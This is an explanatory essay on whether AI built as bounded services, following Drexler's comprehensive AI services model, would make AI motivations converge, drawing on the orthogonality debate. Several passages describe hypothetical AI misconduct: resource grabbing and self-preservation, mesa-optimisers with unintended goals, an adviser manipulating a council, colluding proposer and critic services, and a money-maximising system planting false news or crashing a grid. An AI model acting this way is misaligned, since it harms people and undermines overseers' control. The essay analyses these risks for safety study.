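# Bounded AI services instead of general optimisers: would AI motivations converge?

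## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A bounded service is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a task, using limited resources in limited time. One example is a program that translates a contract and then stops. A general optimiser is a system that uses broad abilities to push the world towards a goal with no limit on scope or time. The standard hypothetical example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips everywhere and for ever. Whether advanced AI comes to resemble bounded services or general optimisers is relevant to the older question of whether knowing how intelligent a system is helps anyone guess its goals.

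Arepo (2022), a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists nine scenarios in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* in which intelligence and motivation would turn out to go together. The third is: "We might default to building AIs as bounded services rather than general optimisers."

The body of the post gives no further argument for the claim. A footnote adds that services seem more consistent with AI development so far than a picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. In that picture, an "AI arrow" creeps up a scale of intelligence, past mice and chimpanzees, while people go on thinking of AIs as dumb. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the reasoning behind it. Measured by neurons or evolutionary work, the gap between a mouse and a chimp is immense and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein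 is trivial, though people tend to treat the two as about equal. So an AI could look stupid for a long time and then cross the whole human range very quickly.

The footnote does not explain why services fit the record better. Presumably, the reason is that by 2022 developers had produced chess engines, translators and image generators, each very good at its own task but unable to do most of what a mouse can do, and nothing that resembled a single creature becoming more generally intelligent in stages. That is reasonable, but it only describes products up to 2022. It leaves open what motivations such systems would have and whether the pattern will last.

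The idea of AI as services comes from K. Eric Drexler. Studies of superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) have typically assumed an AI that acts as the mind of a rational, goal-directed agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) aims to replace that assumption. Its abstract starts from what AI systems do, which is "provide services by performing tasks". Drexler calls the resulting model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In this model, general ability comes from an expanding set of services, including one that develops new services.

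Arepo lists eight other scenarios in which AI motivations might converge. Human-compatible motivations might prove about as easy to build as any others, in which case developers would mostly build them, since those are the ones they want. The easiest way to build AI might be to copy evolved brains or rerun evolution, and the results would have motives like those of evolved creatures. An AI might be unable to model social behaviour without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Most of the rest depend on consciousness or the nature of morality. Arepo finds seven of the nine scenarios plausible, including bounded services, but takes no position on how likely any of them is. He adds that in some of them, perhaps including bounded services, convergence could be strong in the short term and much weaker in the long run. He thinks that is good enough in practice, because friendly AI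 with a decent head start would leave later paperclip maximisers little chance against it.

### Intelligence, goals and agents

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A navigation app that predicts traffic and picks a quick route has a little of it. The definition doesn't require good values. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he could still be superb at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

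A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. For example, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for many people because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but hardly anyone has it as a final goal.

Bostrom uses these terms to state two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, an AI of any intelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or of calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

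The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The machine that calculates pi does better with more computers and does nothing once it is switched off. This is convergence on means, while Arepo's question is about convergence on final goals (he uses "motivations" and "terminal goals" interchangeably). The two are easy to confuse because people call both "convergence", but AIs with very different final goals could still all seek electricity.

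Bostrom gives three ways to predict an AI's motives. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If somebody makes an AI by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If the final goal is unknown, one can still reason about the means that almost any goal would call for. Arepo's bounded-services scenario is an example of the first, since developers choose to build systems for limited tasks and the systems' motives may follow from that design.

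An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about a goal, such as a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. As a rough test, Armstrong (2013) says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that an agent has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. An agent need not be a general optimiser, because its goal can be small. The coding assistant, for example, may be finished once the tests pass.

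A foundation model is one large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. The same model can summarise a medical record in one product and write software in another. Foundation models are hard to classify as either services or optimisers, because the task may be narrow while the model's abilities are very broad.

### Three readings of one thesis

Arepo's main complaint is that people slide between three claims that all go by the name of orthogonality.

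- It is possible for almost any motivation to go with high intelligence, so nothing guarantees that an intelligent AI will be benign.
- We should not in practice expect a strong relationship between intelligence and final goals, and there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- There is almost no relationship at all. Since goals compatible with human existence fill a tiny sliver of the space of goals, an AI will almost certainly have some other goal.

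He calls the slide a motte and bailey, which means defending a safe claim when challenged and returning to the bold one once the challenger has left.

The possibility claim does not establish the other two, because it concerns what could exist, while they concern what will exist and how often. If G is a system's final goal and I is its intelligence, the possibility claim is that for nearly every goal g, a system with high I and G = g could exist. Independence is a claim about probabilities: P(G = g | I) = P(G = g), whatever the level of I. If 999 in every 1,000 highly intelligent systems ever built wanted only to finish the job in hand, the possibility claim would still be true, because the sand-counter could exist. One commenter under the post borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: cars could in principle have any goals, but this has almost no bearing on the goals that real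 cars will have.

In his wiki entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a space of all the minds that can be described in a million bits. A claim that at least one of these minds has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. This is a good reason to believe that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but to estimate how common such minds would be, we would also need to know how developers pick from the space.

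The thesis's defenders mostly grant this. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. Armstrong writes that designers will probably aim for a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky calls it a statement about the design space of possible agents and says explicitly that it does not cover what a human researcher would want to build. He still needs it as a premise for concluding that one can build a nice AI and that a badly built AI will not decide on its own to be nice.

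Arepo blames the language for this confusion. Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong says in one place that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but he is easily read as saying that all pairings are about equally likely. Arepo also ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. He guesses that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading, and polls this small can't support a much more precise estimate.

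People still argue over the distinction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, separates "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality, concedes the logical claim entirely and disputes the empirical one. It argues that competition and self-improvement favour systems whose goals involve gaining more intelligence and keeping options open, so a fixed, petty goal such as making paperclips tends to lose out. That would be a strong relationship between intelligence and motivation. The essay expects the winning systems to care about capability, but offers no guarantee that humans can live with them.

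### Correlation, convergence and independence

If there is a relationship, what kind? Arepo defines three terms in an appendix.

- Correlation: knowing how intelligent an agent is helps to predict what it wants.
- Convergence: "the higher an agent's general intelligence, the more predictable its motivations are".
- Independence: no relationship between the two, or only a very weak one.

If simple systems always sought food and clever ones always sought status, motivation would be perfectly correlated with intelligence, because knowing how intelligent a system was would tell us what it wanted. There would be no convergence, however, since the clever systems would be no more predictable than the simple ones. Motivations would converge if simple systems wanted all sorts of things and nearly all very clever ones wanted knowledge. He acknowledges that these definitions are makeshift, because motivations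 have no natural order and so cannot simply be plotted on an axis.

Intelligence and motives can be independent even if every AI system has the same motives. If systems at every level of intelligence had the single goal of completing their current task, knowing how intelligent a system was would not help anyone guess its motives, so independence would hold. Yet anyone could predict those motives with confidence. We can call this case uniformity. It shows that independence alone does not make misaligned AI likely. The pessimistic conclusion also needs the premise that goals are scattered over a huge space.

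Armstrong uses "convergence" for the much stricter claim that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals". By "small" he means smaller than the range of goals that humans now have. He also describes a weaker claim, incompleteness, that there are large categories of goals no human-designed superintelligence could have. Incompleteness would be enough to refute orthogonality.

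His case against convergence is that designers would resist it. Someone who wants a superintelligence with goal G, and suspects that intelligence changes a system's goals, will try everything they can to preserve G. Convergence in his sense requires all such efforts to fail. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

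This argument is persuasive against the claim that AI motivations must converge. It does little to refute the bounded-services claim, which assumes that designers get what they aim for and that most of them aim for the same sort of thing. The chess computer is a fairly good example in favour of that claim. Arepo distinguishes relationships that must hold from those that probably will, and strong relationships from weak ones. Armstrong argues against a strong relationship that must hold. Human motivations are quite similar even though they don't logically have to be.

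An outcome, meaning where motivations end up, is human-friendly if high intelligences tend towards behaviour that is friendly to humans. It is benign if they tend towards morally optimal behaviour, whatever that turns out to be. An outcome can be one without being the other. In the last of the nine scenarios, AIs have thoroughly nonhuman motives that are, in some objective sense, better than ours, but people might not enjoy the result. Motivations can also converge on something neither benign nor human-friendly, a possibility suggested by Bostrom's remark that an AI with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

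### What the commenters said

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that Arepo had overstated how many experts argue from orthogonality to the difficulty of alignment. He sees the thesis as one small part of the case for worry, which also needs instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it) and the chance that training produces goals nobody intended. Arepo replied that his claim was not about experts but about the much larger group of non-experts who decide where to give money and what careers to take up. One commenter said that until reading the post they had thought orthogonality was the main reason for researchers' concern.

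Byrnes's other objection was about sampling. He accepted something like "no statistical relationship" across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, but said that human programmers do not pick algorithms from that space at random, and he thought it much less likely that the AI they create will have a randomly selected goal. Arepo answered that he could not make sense of a statistical relationship over a space without actual instances in it. He said everyone agrees that age and death go together, despite the huge space of possible old people. The disagreement is about which population is being described, and a claim about what developers will build by default has to describe the systems they build.

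Some people still argued from random draws. The post quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. Another commenter proposed estimating the size of the space of possible values, assuming a random starting point, and then adjusting for the evidence. But that evidence includes the fact that programmers want certain motivations and do not want to die, which could outweigh the starting estimate.

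Some of the thread was about whether intelligent systems grab resources. Arepo doubted it, arguing that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, uses whatever computing power it gets without looking for more, and that people like Jeff Bezos are matched by people like the physicist Edward Witten, who draws few outside resources towards his work. Someone replied that AlphaZero is not smart enough to count, and that evolution has left humans imperfectly rational and broadly decent. AlphaZero is weak evidence in any case, because it can only make moves in a game and so could not seek more hardware whatever its goal.

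The exchange most relevant to bounded services was about what "by default" means. A commenter had argued that many people expect alignment to happen by default, and that orthogonality is useful for changing their minds. Arepo found the phrase unclear. AI might be very likely to work out, he wrote, because "per Drexler, we just don't code AI as an unbounded optimiser", and one might still call that "by default". He added that for the moment he had no idea what to think. The commenter explained that he meant business as usual, without a concerted effort against existential risk, and agreed that Drexler's services would be an example. But he thought the plan was very likely to fail, for two reasons. First, training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal it acquired in training, which may differ from the goal its developers intended. Second, sufficiently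 powerful systems may come to seek survival and resources as means, whatever their task.

The commenter's objection leaves alone the prediction about what developers will try to build. He disputes what they will get. The claim therefore depends on three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

1. Do developers build bounded services by default, and do they go on doing so when they could build something more general?
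2. Would a bounded service have bounded motivations, or could it want more than its task requires?
3. If its motivations were bounded, would that make AI motivations alike, or friendly to humans?

The last question matters because bounded services can work towards opposite ends. A spam filter and a program that writes spam each do a small job and stop, and neither has long-term goals, but only the filter is useful to the inbox's owner.

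## How could limited services add up to general intelligence?

Drexler thinks that systems that are each far from general intelligence, such as spam filters, translators and chess engines, could together amount to it if there are enough of them and some of them build the others. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, sets out the argument in steps. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, which in future will include more of the tasks that people do now. Research and development is also a bundle of tasks, so AI systems will take those over as well, and AI technology will then improve AI technology. Whenever somebody needs an ability that no existing system has, a service can then build a system that has it.

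Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended capacity to gain new abilities. An individual person has it, but in his model no single AI system needs to.

### What limits a task

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He says that ordinary development objectives are limited in purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects, and elsewhere he adds time. A self-driving car's purpose, for example, is to get a passenger to an address. Its software controls only that car, usually on particular streets, and uses the computer and battery on board. The job ends on arrival. The car is allowed to delay the traffic behind it slightly, but not to hit a cyclist.

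These limits don't restrict how intelligent the system can be. A program that runs experiments in one cancer laboratory could run them far better than any human biologist. Drexler relies here on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which a very intelligent system can have a small goal.

Whether a task is bounded depends partly on how people divide up the work, even when the job looks too big for limited services. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, imagined giving a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer, and the system might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody does biomedical research as one task. Some people develop laboratory techniques, some model cells, some decide which projects get money, and regulators and patients have a say too. AI systems could take on these jobs separately, and then no system would have "cure cancer" as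 its goal.

### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

An AI system can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. Drexler's example is machine translation. A really good translator would have to know about chemistry, sport, history and what motivates people, but its task would still be to take in a piece of text, return a piece of text in another language, and stop. A programmer would write this as T : string → string. More knowledge makes the output better, but the output is still text.

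His evidence comes from Google's translation systems of 2016. Engineers trained them on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One network with 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers) handled 12 language pairs almost as well as the best networks built for a single pair. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network, whatever language they came from. The network had apparently learned something like meaning, but used it only to translate. The training data, the scoring and the limits on computing power fixed the task implicitly, without anyone writing a formal definition of translation.

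This is good evidence that a system can combine broad knowledge with a narrow task. But translation is a very favourable example, because a translator can affect the world only through the text it returns, and each text is a fresh job. Drexler says it is an open question how many other tasks are like this. He also says the same understanding of the world would be enormously risky in an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint. The translator's safety therefore comes from its task, not from its knowledge.

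### Learning, doing and building

We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. In people, learning and competence nearly always occur together, but they can be separated. Drexler imagines an expert who has taken a drug that stops her from forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent.

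AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They train a system, freeze it and release it, and the released version does not need to keep learning. This is true even in reinforcement learning, where a training program gives each of a system's attempts a score, called a "reward", and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The finished system works without receiving any rewards.

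Self-driving cars show why the separation is useful. If 100,000 cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers as much in one hour on the road as a single car would in about eleven years of nonstop driving. The centre can train a new version on all this experience, test it and send it to every car, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

Providing a service and developing it are different jobs. A translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery for making translation systems. Development is also limited by a budget and a deadline, and it ends when it delivers a working system. Keeping the two jobs separate also means that people use the same system the developers tested, which may not be true of a system that keeps changing itself.

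Drexler accepts that developers can combine learning and action in one system. He has shown that they can also keep the two separate and often benefit from doing so, but this doesn't establish how often they will choose to.

### Improvement without a self-improving machine

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, which could start an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured this as a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler accepts that the explosion could happen but sees no need for the agent. His argument has three steps:

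1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do everything people can do will reject that step, but Drexler is arguing with people who already expect superintelligence, and they have little reason to object.

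AI systems can improve AI without any of them modifying itself. AI research consists of fairly separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires general intelligence. Suppose that one system proposes network designs, another trains them and a third measures the results. Developers then use the best design to build the next version of the proposer, and the next round goes faster. Parts of this process existed when Drexler was writing. By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the programs should search through.

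Drexler adds that a self-improving agent would be harder to build, because it would have to do all the same research, and putting that research inside a single agent doesn't make it simpler. This seems right, and it removes one common reason for thinking that superintelligence must arrive as an agent, though somebody could still build one.

People might slow this process down, in which case competition would push them out of it. Drexler accepts that taking part in each round slows the process, but argues that people can guide it by setting objectives, and monitor it for trouble, from outside without delaying it. He is thinking here of basic research, which produces things like better training methods and need not interact with the outside world. He expects applications, which do interact with it, to need much more human involvement. Monitoring is the weak point in his argument, because he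 leaves aside what the monitors should look for and how they should step in, and both become harder the faster the research goes.

### From narrow services to broad ability

Drexler expects some AI services to coordinate others, much as managers coordinate the staff of a company. A chemical company with chemists, accountants, engineers and receptionists can do far more than any one of them, and its managers need only a little of what each of them knows. Similarly, a car that can chat with its passengers would combine separate systems for vision, route planning and speech. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts developed their specialities in training, without anyone assigning them.

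With millions of services, how would a request find the right one? Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a long list of numbers, a vector, so that similar tasks have similar vectors. A common measure of closeness between a task t and a service s is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs when the vectors have many components. The system passes the request to the service with the highest similarity.

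Drexler pictures each AI service as a tile covering part of a floor, where the floor is the full range of tasks. In this picture, the services together amount to general intelligence if they can eventually fill every gap. For example, an existing service might translate a Portuguese contract, but if a customer needs a dialect that no system has learned, a development service has to gather recordings and train a new translator. That customer waits longer and pays more than the next one, who can use the finished translator. If the development service can't cope, the request goes to a broader research service, which is even slower and more expensive.

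Matching tasks to services is practical. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already used this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But finding a product for a shopper is much easier than breaking an unfamiliar problem into pieces that existing services can handle. Drexler gives that job to higher-level services that delegate as managers do, and this is perhaps the part of the model that most needs more detail.

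These services could look like one assistant to a user, since one of them could be the point of contact for the rest. Drexler denies that this would make them a single agent. In 2019 he was also sceptical about one system covering everything, and found it hard to imagine what that could mean across the whole range of human knowledge. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted well, even though language models had turned out very unlike what he had expected.

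### How optimisation can narrow a system

Drexler argues that whether stronger optimisation makes AI more dangerous depends on the objective, though people who worry about AI often assume that it does. The more engineers optimise a vehicle for one purpose, the less it can do besides. A car optimised for racing, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers.

For an AI system, the idea needs an objective with costs in it. One simple way to write it is:

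score = value of the result − a × resources used − b × off-task effects

Here a and b are weights that the developers choose. Suppose two translators both produce work worth 90 points. One uses 10 points' worth of computing, and the other uses 25 because it also plans delivery routes. Neither has off-task effects. With a = 1 they score 80 and 65, so the route planner loses. A more powerful optimiser is better at finding and cutting such waste. But a paperclip maximiser with no penalties for computing or off-task effects would nearly always gain from more planning and more machinery.

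The value term needs limits too. If the developers count only the quality of this translation, the system gets no credit for effects in distant places or future years. Drexler notes that the weights need not match real prices, so developers could penalise the use of computing power heavily just to keep a system small. Elaborate schemes need a lot of planning, which would lower the system's score. He writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He argues similarly that a limited task gives a system no reason to seek survival or resources beyond what the task needs.

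The argument holds if developers can fill in the formula, but it is not obvious that they can. Computing power is easy to measure, but off-task effects are much harder because somebody has to decide which effects matter to people. Drexler proposes training separate models on news, law, fiction and similar material to predict what people would approve of.

Another assumption is that abilities outside the task cost extra. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A foundation model can do both, and one large model may be cheaper than a separate model for each task. Pressure to save money would then leave the extra abilities in place, although it might still discourage their use during a job.

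### Designing a bridge

Engineering design, such as designing a new bridge for a city, is a hard test for the model because it seems to call for the kind of agent that people fear. A good design system has to understand the outside world, make plans and talk to people. Drexler breaks the work into smaller tasks, much as human engineers do.

| Step | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
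| Specifying | One service turns conversation and sketches into a rough description. Another turns the description into technical requirements. | What the bridge is for, and whether the requirements are right |
| Proposing | Several design services produce different candidates, drawing on a library of earlier designs. | Whether to suggest an approach or rule one out |
| Criticising | Independent services look for faults, and for consequences that people would dislike. | Which objections are serious |
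| Testing | Simulators put each design through traffic, wind and floods, and score it against the requirements. | How much risk is acceptable |
| Choosing | An advisory service sets out the best designs with their costs, benefits and risks. | Which bridge to build, if any |
| Learning from use | Monitoring services compare the finished bridge with the predictions, and development services use the results to improve the design services. | What to repair or change |

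None of these services has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some overall state of the world. A proposer finishes when it hands over a design, which a critic then checks for flaws. The two might collude, but Drexler argues that their collusion would be fragile if they had different training, information and aims, and kept no memory between jobs.

He doesn't think the items in the right-hand column slow the work down. The city wants a bridge that suits it, and asking people what they want is part of designing one. The simulators can test many candidate designs between council meetings.

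Manipulation could enter when the council chooses a design. Let p be the chance that the council accepts a design, and v the expected value of the result if it does. If the developers train the adviser to maximise p × v, a design worth 100 with a 30% chance of acceptance scores 30. A misleading presentation that raised the chance to 90% would raise the score to 90 without improving the bridge. Drexler proposes scoring only v, so that the misleading presentation gains nothing. However, he warns that the market could bring the problem back. If cities buy whichever adviser writes the most appealing reports, appealing advisers will displace accurate ones.

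The council could also hand the final choice to the machine. Drexler thinks people have little reason to do so for big decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He expects AI systems to take control of immediate decisions where speed matters more, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading.

### Description and recommendation

In his slides, Drexler describes the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part, which was plainly true in 2019, is that AI advances through increasingly automated research, which results in products that perform tasks such as translating text or recognising faces.

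Drexler then predicts that the same pattern can extend to every task, at a level far above human ability, without any sudden break along the way, and that general agents would be harder to build, riskier and no more useful. He therefore recommends that developers keep to the pattern deliberately and that safety guidelines include this advice. He thinks it fortunate that the safe course is close to what developers already do, since people more readily adopt advice that doesn't slow them down.

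The forecast is much less well supported than the description. Most of the arguments for it show that services could do everything a general agent could do, not that nobody will build one. Drexler writes that many people want to build artificial general intelligence, and that this will probably happen "unless actively prevented". He expects powerful services to come first and general agents later. Citing him only for the view that bounded services are the default leaves out that he didn't expect the default to last by itself.

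### The risks that Drexler names

Drexler devotes a chapter to the dangers of his own model. The most awkward is that services would make dangerous agents easier to build. If a collection of services can develop any kind of AI system, it can develop a general, autonomous agent that modifies itself. Drexler accepts that such an agent could threaten humanity's existence, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes that people would by then have very capable services for advice and security, and so would have strong defences against the agent, though this depends on their having prepared.

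Other dangers don't require such an agent. Criminals and hostile governments could use the services too. People with no bad intentions could still disrupt employment, privacy or the military balance, because a service that helps one person may threaten another. Some services would harm the people who welcomed them. In 2019 AI was already making games more addictive, and Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it both to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible. He expects ordinary harms like these to arrive sooner than most people think, because automated research would speed up progress.

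Services might also interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding this need more study.

Finally, somebody might set an unlimited goal on purpose. Drexler describes a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall, then plant false news or crash a power grid to bring them down. It could also use all the other AI services of the day to help.

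## If AI were built this way, what exactly would converge?

Suppose, for now, that developers build nearly all advanced AI as bounded services, and that these services want nothing beyond their tasks. People dispute both assumptions. "AI motivations would converge" could mean that systems want the same things, that they all want limited things, that they behave alike, or that they are good to people. Bounded services would produce only some of these outcomes.

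### Orthogonality as a premise

Drexler and Arepo seem at first to contradict each other. Drexler takes the orthogonality thesis as a premise and argues that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a goal as small as translating one sentence. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Arepo offers bounded services as a reason to expect intelligence and motivation to be related, which seems to count against orthogonality.

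But the two positions are compatible, because Drexler's premise is about which combinations engineers could build, and Arepo's scenario is about which ones they would usually choose. Even if engineers could build any combination, they might still usually choose the same few.

Arepo's scenario depends on the premise. If high intelligence forced a system to have vast goals, nobody could build a superintelligent service with a small task. But we can't predict from the premise what developers will choose, since it also allows them to give an equally intelligent system an unlimited goal.

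### Content, scope, behaviour and friendliness

The content of the services' goals would not converge. One service would translate contracts while another designed antibiotics. Armstrong's argument suggests that such goals would vary even more than people's final goals. He points out that people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final ones. People fill in forms, walk dogs, solve equations and put sharks into tanks, often just to earn money. If machines took these instrumental goals as their final goals, he argues, the range of machine goals would grow dramatically. An economy of AI services would do roughly that, because a client's means to an end would become the whole purpose of the system it hires.

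Even if all services share the goal "do the task the client set", they can work against each other. If two companies are suing each other and each hires an AI lawyer, both AIs have that goal, but each is trying to make the other fail. Describing the goal this way is natural for a foundation model that writes both poems and software, but it hides important differences between services.

Scope, meaning how much of the world and how long a future a goal concerns, could converge, because the same kind of limit can apply to very different tasks. A program that calculates pi to a million places and stops has the same subject as one that never stops, but a much smaller scope. Scope also helps with a difficulty Arepo raises about his own definitions. To plot motivations against intelligence, we need to put motivations in order, and he thinks this forces us to pick one theory of value as the benchmark.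 We could order them by scope instead, since an hour is less than a year and one file is less than the whole internet. We can measure scope without settling what is good, but for the same reason, measuring it doesn't show whether a system's goal is a good one.

Behaviour could converge too. A translator and a chess engine have different goals, but both might stop when the job is done and not try to gain power. Drexler argues that pursuing longer-term aims such as power would only waste resources when the task is bounded. Behaviour is easier to observe than motivation but is an unreliable guide to it. A system might leave other people's computers alone because it has no use for them, because it can't reach them, or because it expects to get caught. Its limited goals explain its good behaviour only in the first case.

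Building AI as bounded services would not by itself make it friendly to humans. Armstrong gives the example of a cruise missile's trigger mechanism, which nobody expects to block detonation because people will die. The trigger has a single task and finishes it in moments. It doesn't gather resources, and it does nothing to preserve itself. Drexler lists missiles as an exception to the rule that systems providing services avoid destroying themselves. Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. If it were a bounded service, it would not, and its intelligence would only make it better at hitting the target.

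Dividing work into short jobs might make a friendly system easier to misuse. Armstrong imagines a moral AI that loves humans. Its owner promises it something wonderful if it pursues some other goal for one day, then switches it off without keeping the promise and starts a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong admits that the trick may not work on every AI, but where it does, a long series of one-day jobs could serve a purpose the AI would never have chosen.

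### A small example with numbers

A made-up example shows when a default of bounded services would count as convergence. Suppose that a system's motivation consists of a scope, which is either bounded or unlimited, and one of eight equally likely tasks. Let p be the share of systems with bounded scope, and suppose that scope and task are independent. Then our uncertainty about a system's motivation, measured in bits, is

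H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + log₂ 8

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The last term is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one task out of eight. The rest of the formula is the uncertainty about scope, which is 1 bit when half of all systems are bounded and about 0.29 bits when 95% are.

| Bounded share, less intelligent systems | Bounded share, more intelligent systems | Uncertainty as intelligence rises | Result |
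|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 3.29 bits throughout | Uniformity |
| 50% | 95% | 4 bits, falling to 3.29 | Convergence on limited scope |
| 95% | 50% | 3.29 bits, rising to 4 | Divergence |
| 50% | 5% | 4 bits, falling to 3.29 | Convergence on unlimited scope |

If 95% of systems are bounded at every level of intelligence, we can predict a system's scope quite well, but knowing how intelligent it is doesn't improve the prediction. Convergence in Arepo's sense requires motivations to become more predictable as intelligence rises, so it happens only when the share of bounded systems changes with intelligence in a way that reduces uncertainty. The last row shows that convergence can be bad, because uncertainty falls by the same amount whether nearly all the most intelligent systems are bounded or nearly all of them want something without limit.

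The second row seems unlikely, judging by ordinary software, because it requires many of the less intelligent systems to have unlimited goals. Most simple programs do one thing and stop, and few could pursue a world-spanning goal if they had one. If nearly all weak systems are bounded anyway, the share of bounded systems can't rise much. A default of bounded services would then produce uniformity, or divergence if some developers built general optimisers once they knew how. The second row could still come true if developers were careless about goals while their systems were weak and became strict later.

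Divergence would be the most worrying of these outcomes, even though most systems would be harmless. As Arepo writes in his appendix, "Universally benevolent ostriches won't help us much" if superintelligences have wildly different goals.

Even in the second row, the relationship between intelligence and motivation would be weak. Suppose half of all systems belong to the less intelligent group and half to the more intelligent one. Someone who doesn't know which group a system is in has about 3.85 bits of uncertainty about its motivation. Learning the group removes only about 0.2 bits on average. With a million equally likely tasks instead of eight, the tasks alone would account for about 20 bits of uncertainty, and scope would account for at most one.

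But the number of bits doesn't measure importance. Whether a system translates Portuguese or Danish matters mainly to the client, while whether its goal has any limits could matter to everyone. Scope might therefore converge in a way that involves few bits yet is extremely important in practice.

The remaining 5% could be important too. A commenter under *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that AI systems might come close to compatibility with humans without quite reaching it, and that "all the doom flows through the gap". In his view, safety has to be watertight the first time anyone deploys a sufficiently powerful AI. He is right that a high average doesn't guarantee safety, but the danger from one exception depends on how powerful it is relative to the other systems. A single unlimited system among thousands of equally capable services would face a lot of opposition if people had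 set some of those services to watch for it. If it were far more capable than all of them, the 95% would offer little protection.

The percentages also depend on whether we count copies of the same AI separately. Armstrong notes that a niche goal becomes common if somebody copies an AI with that goal a million times. A developer could greatly raise the share of AIs that are bounded by running more copies of one translator, but the danger from any unlimited system wouldn't change.

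### Designers as the common cause

Intelligence and bounded goals would go together because developers, customers and regulators would choose the goals, not because intelligence produces them. Tall buildings are similarly more likely than cottages to have sprinklers because building codes require them, and a city that repealed its code could soon have towers without any.

To see this, imagine making a translation service ten times as intelligent while its developers keep the task the same. It translates better, and its goal is still to translate. Now imagine keeping its intelligence the same while the developers change the task to writing advertisements. The goal changes at once. In symbols, if D stands for the conditions under which people developed the system, then

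P(G | I, D) = P(G | D)

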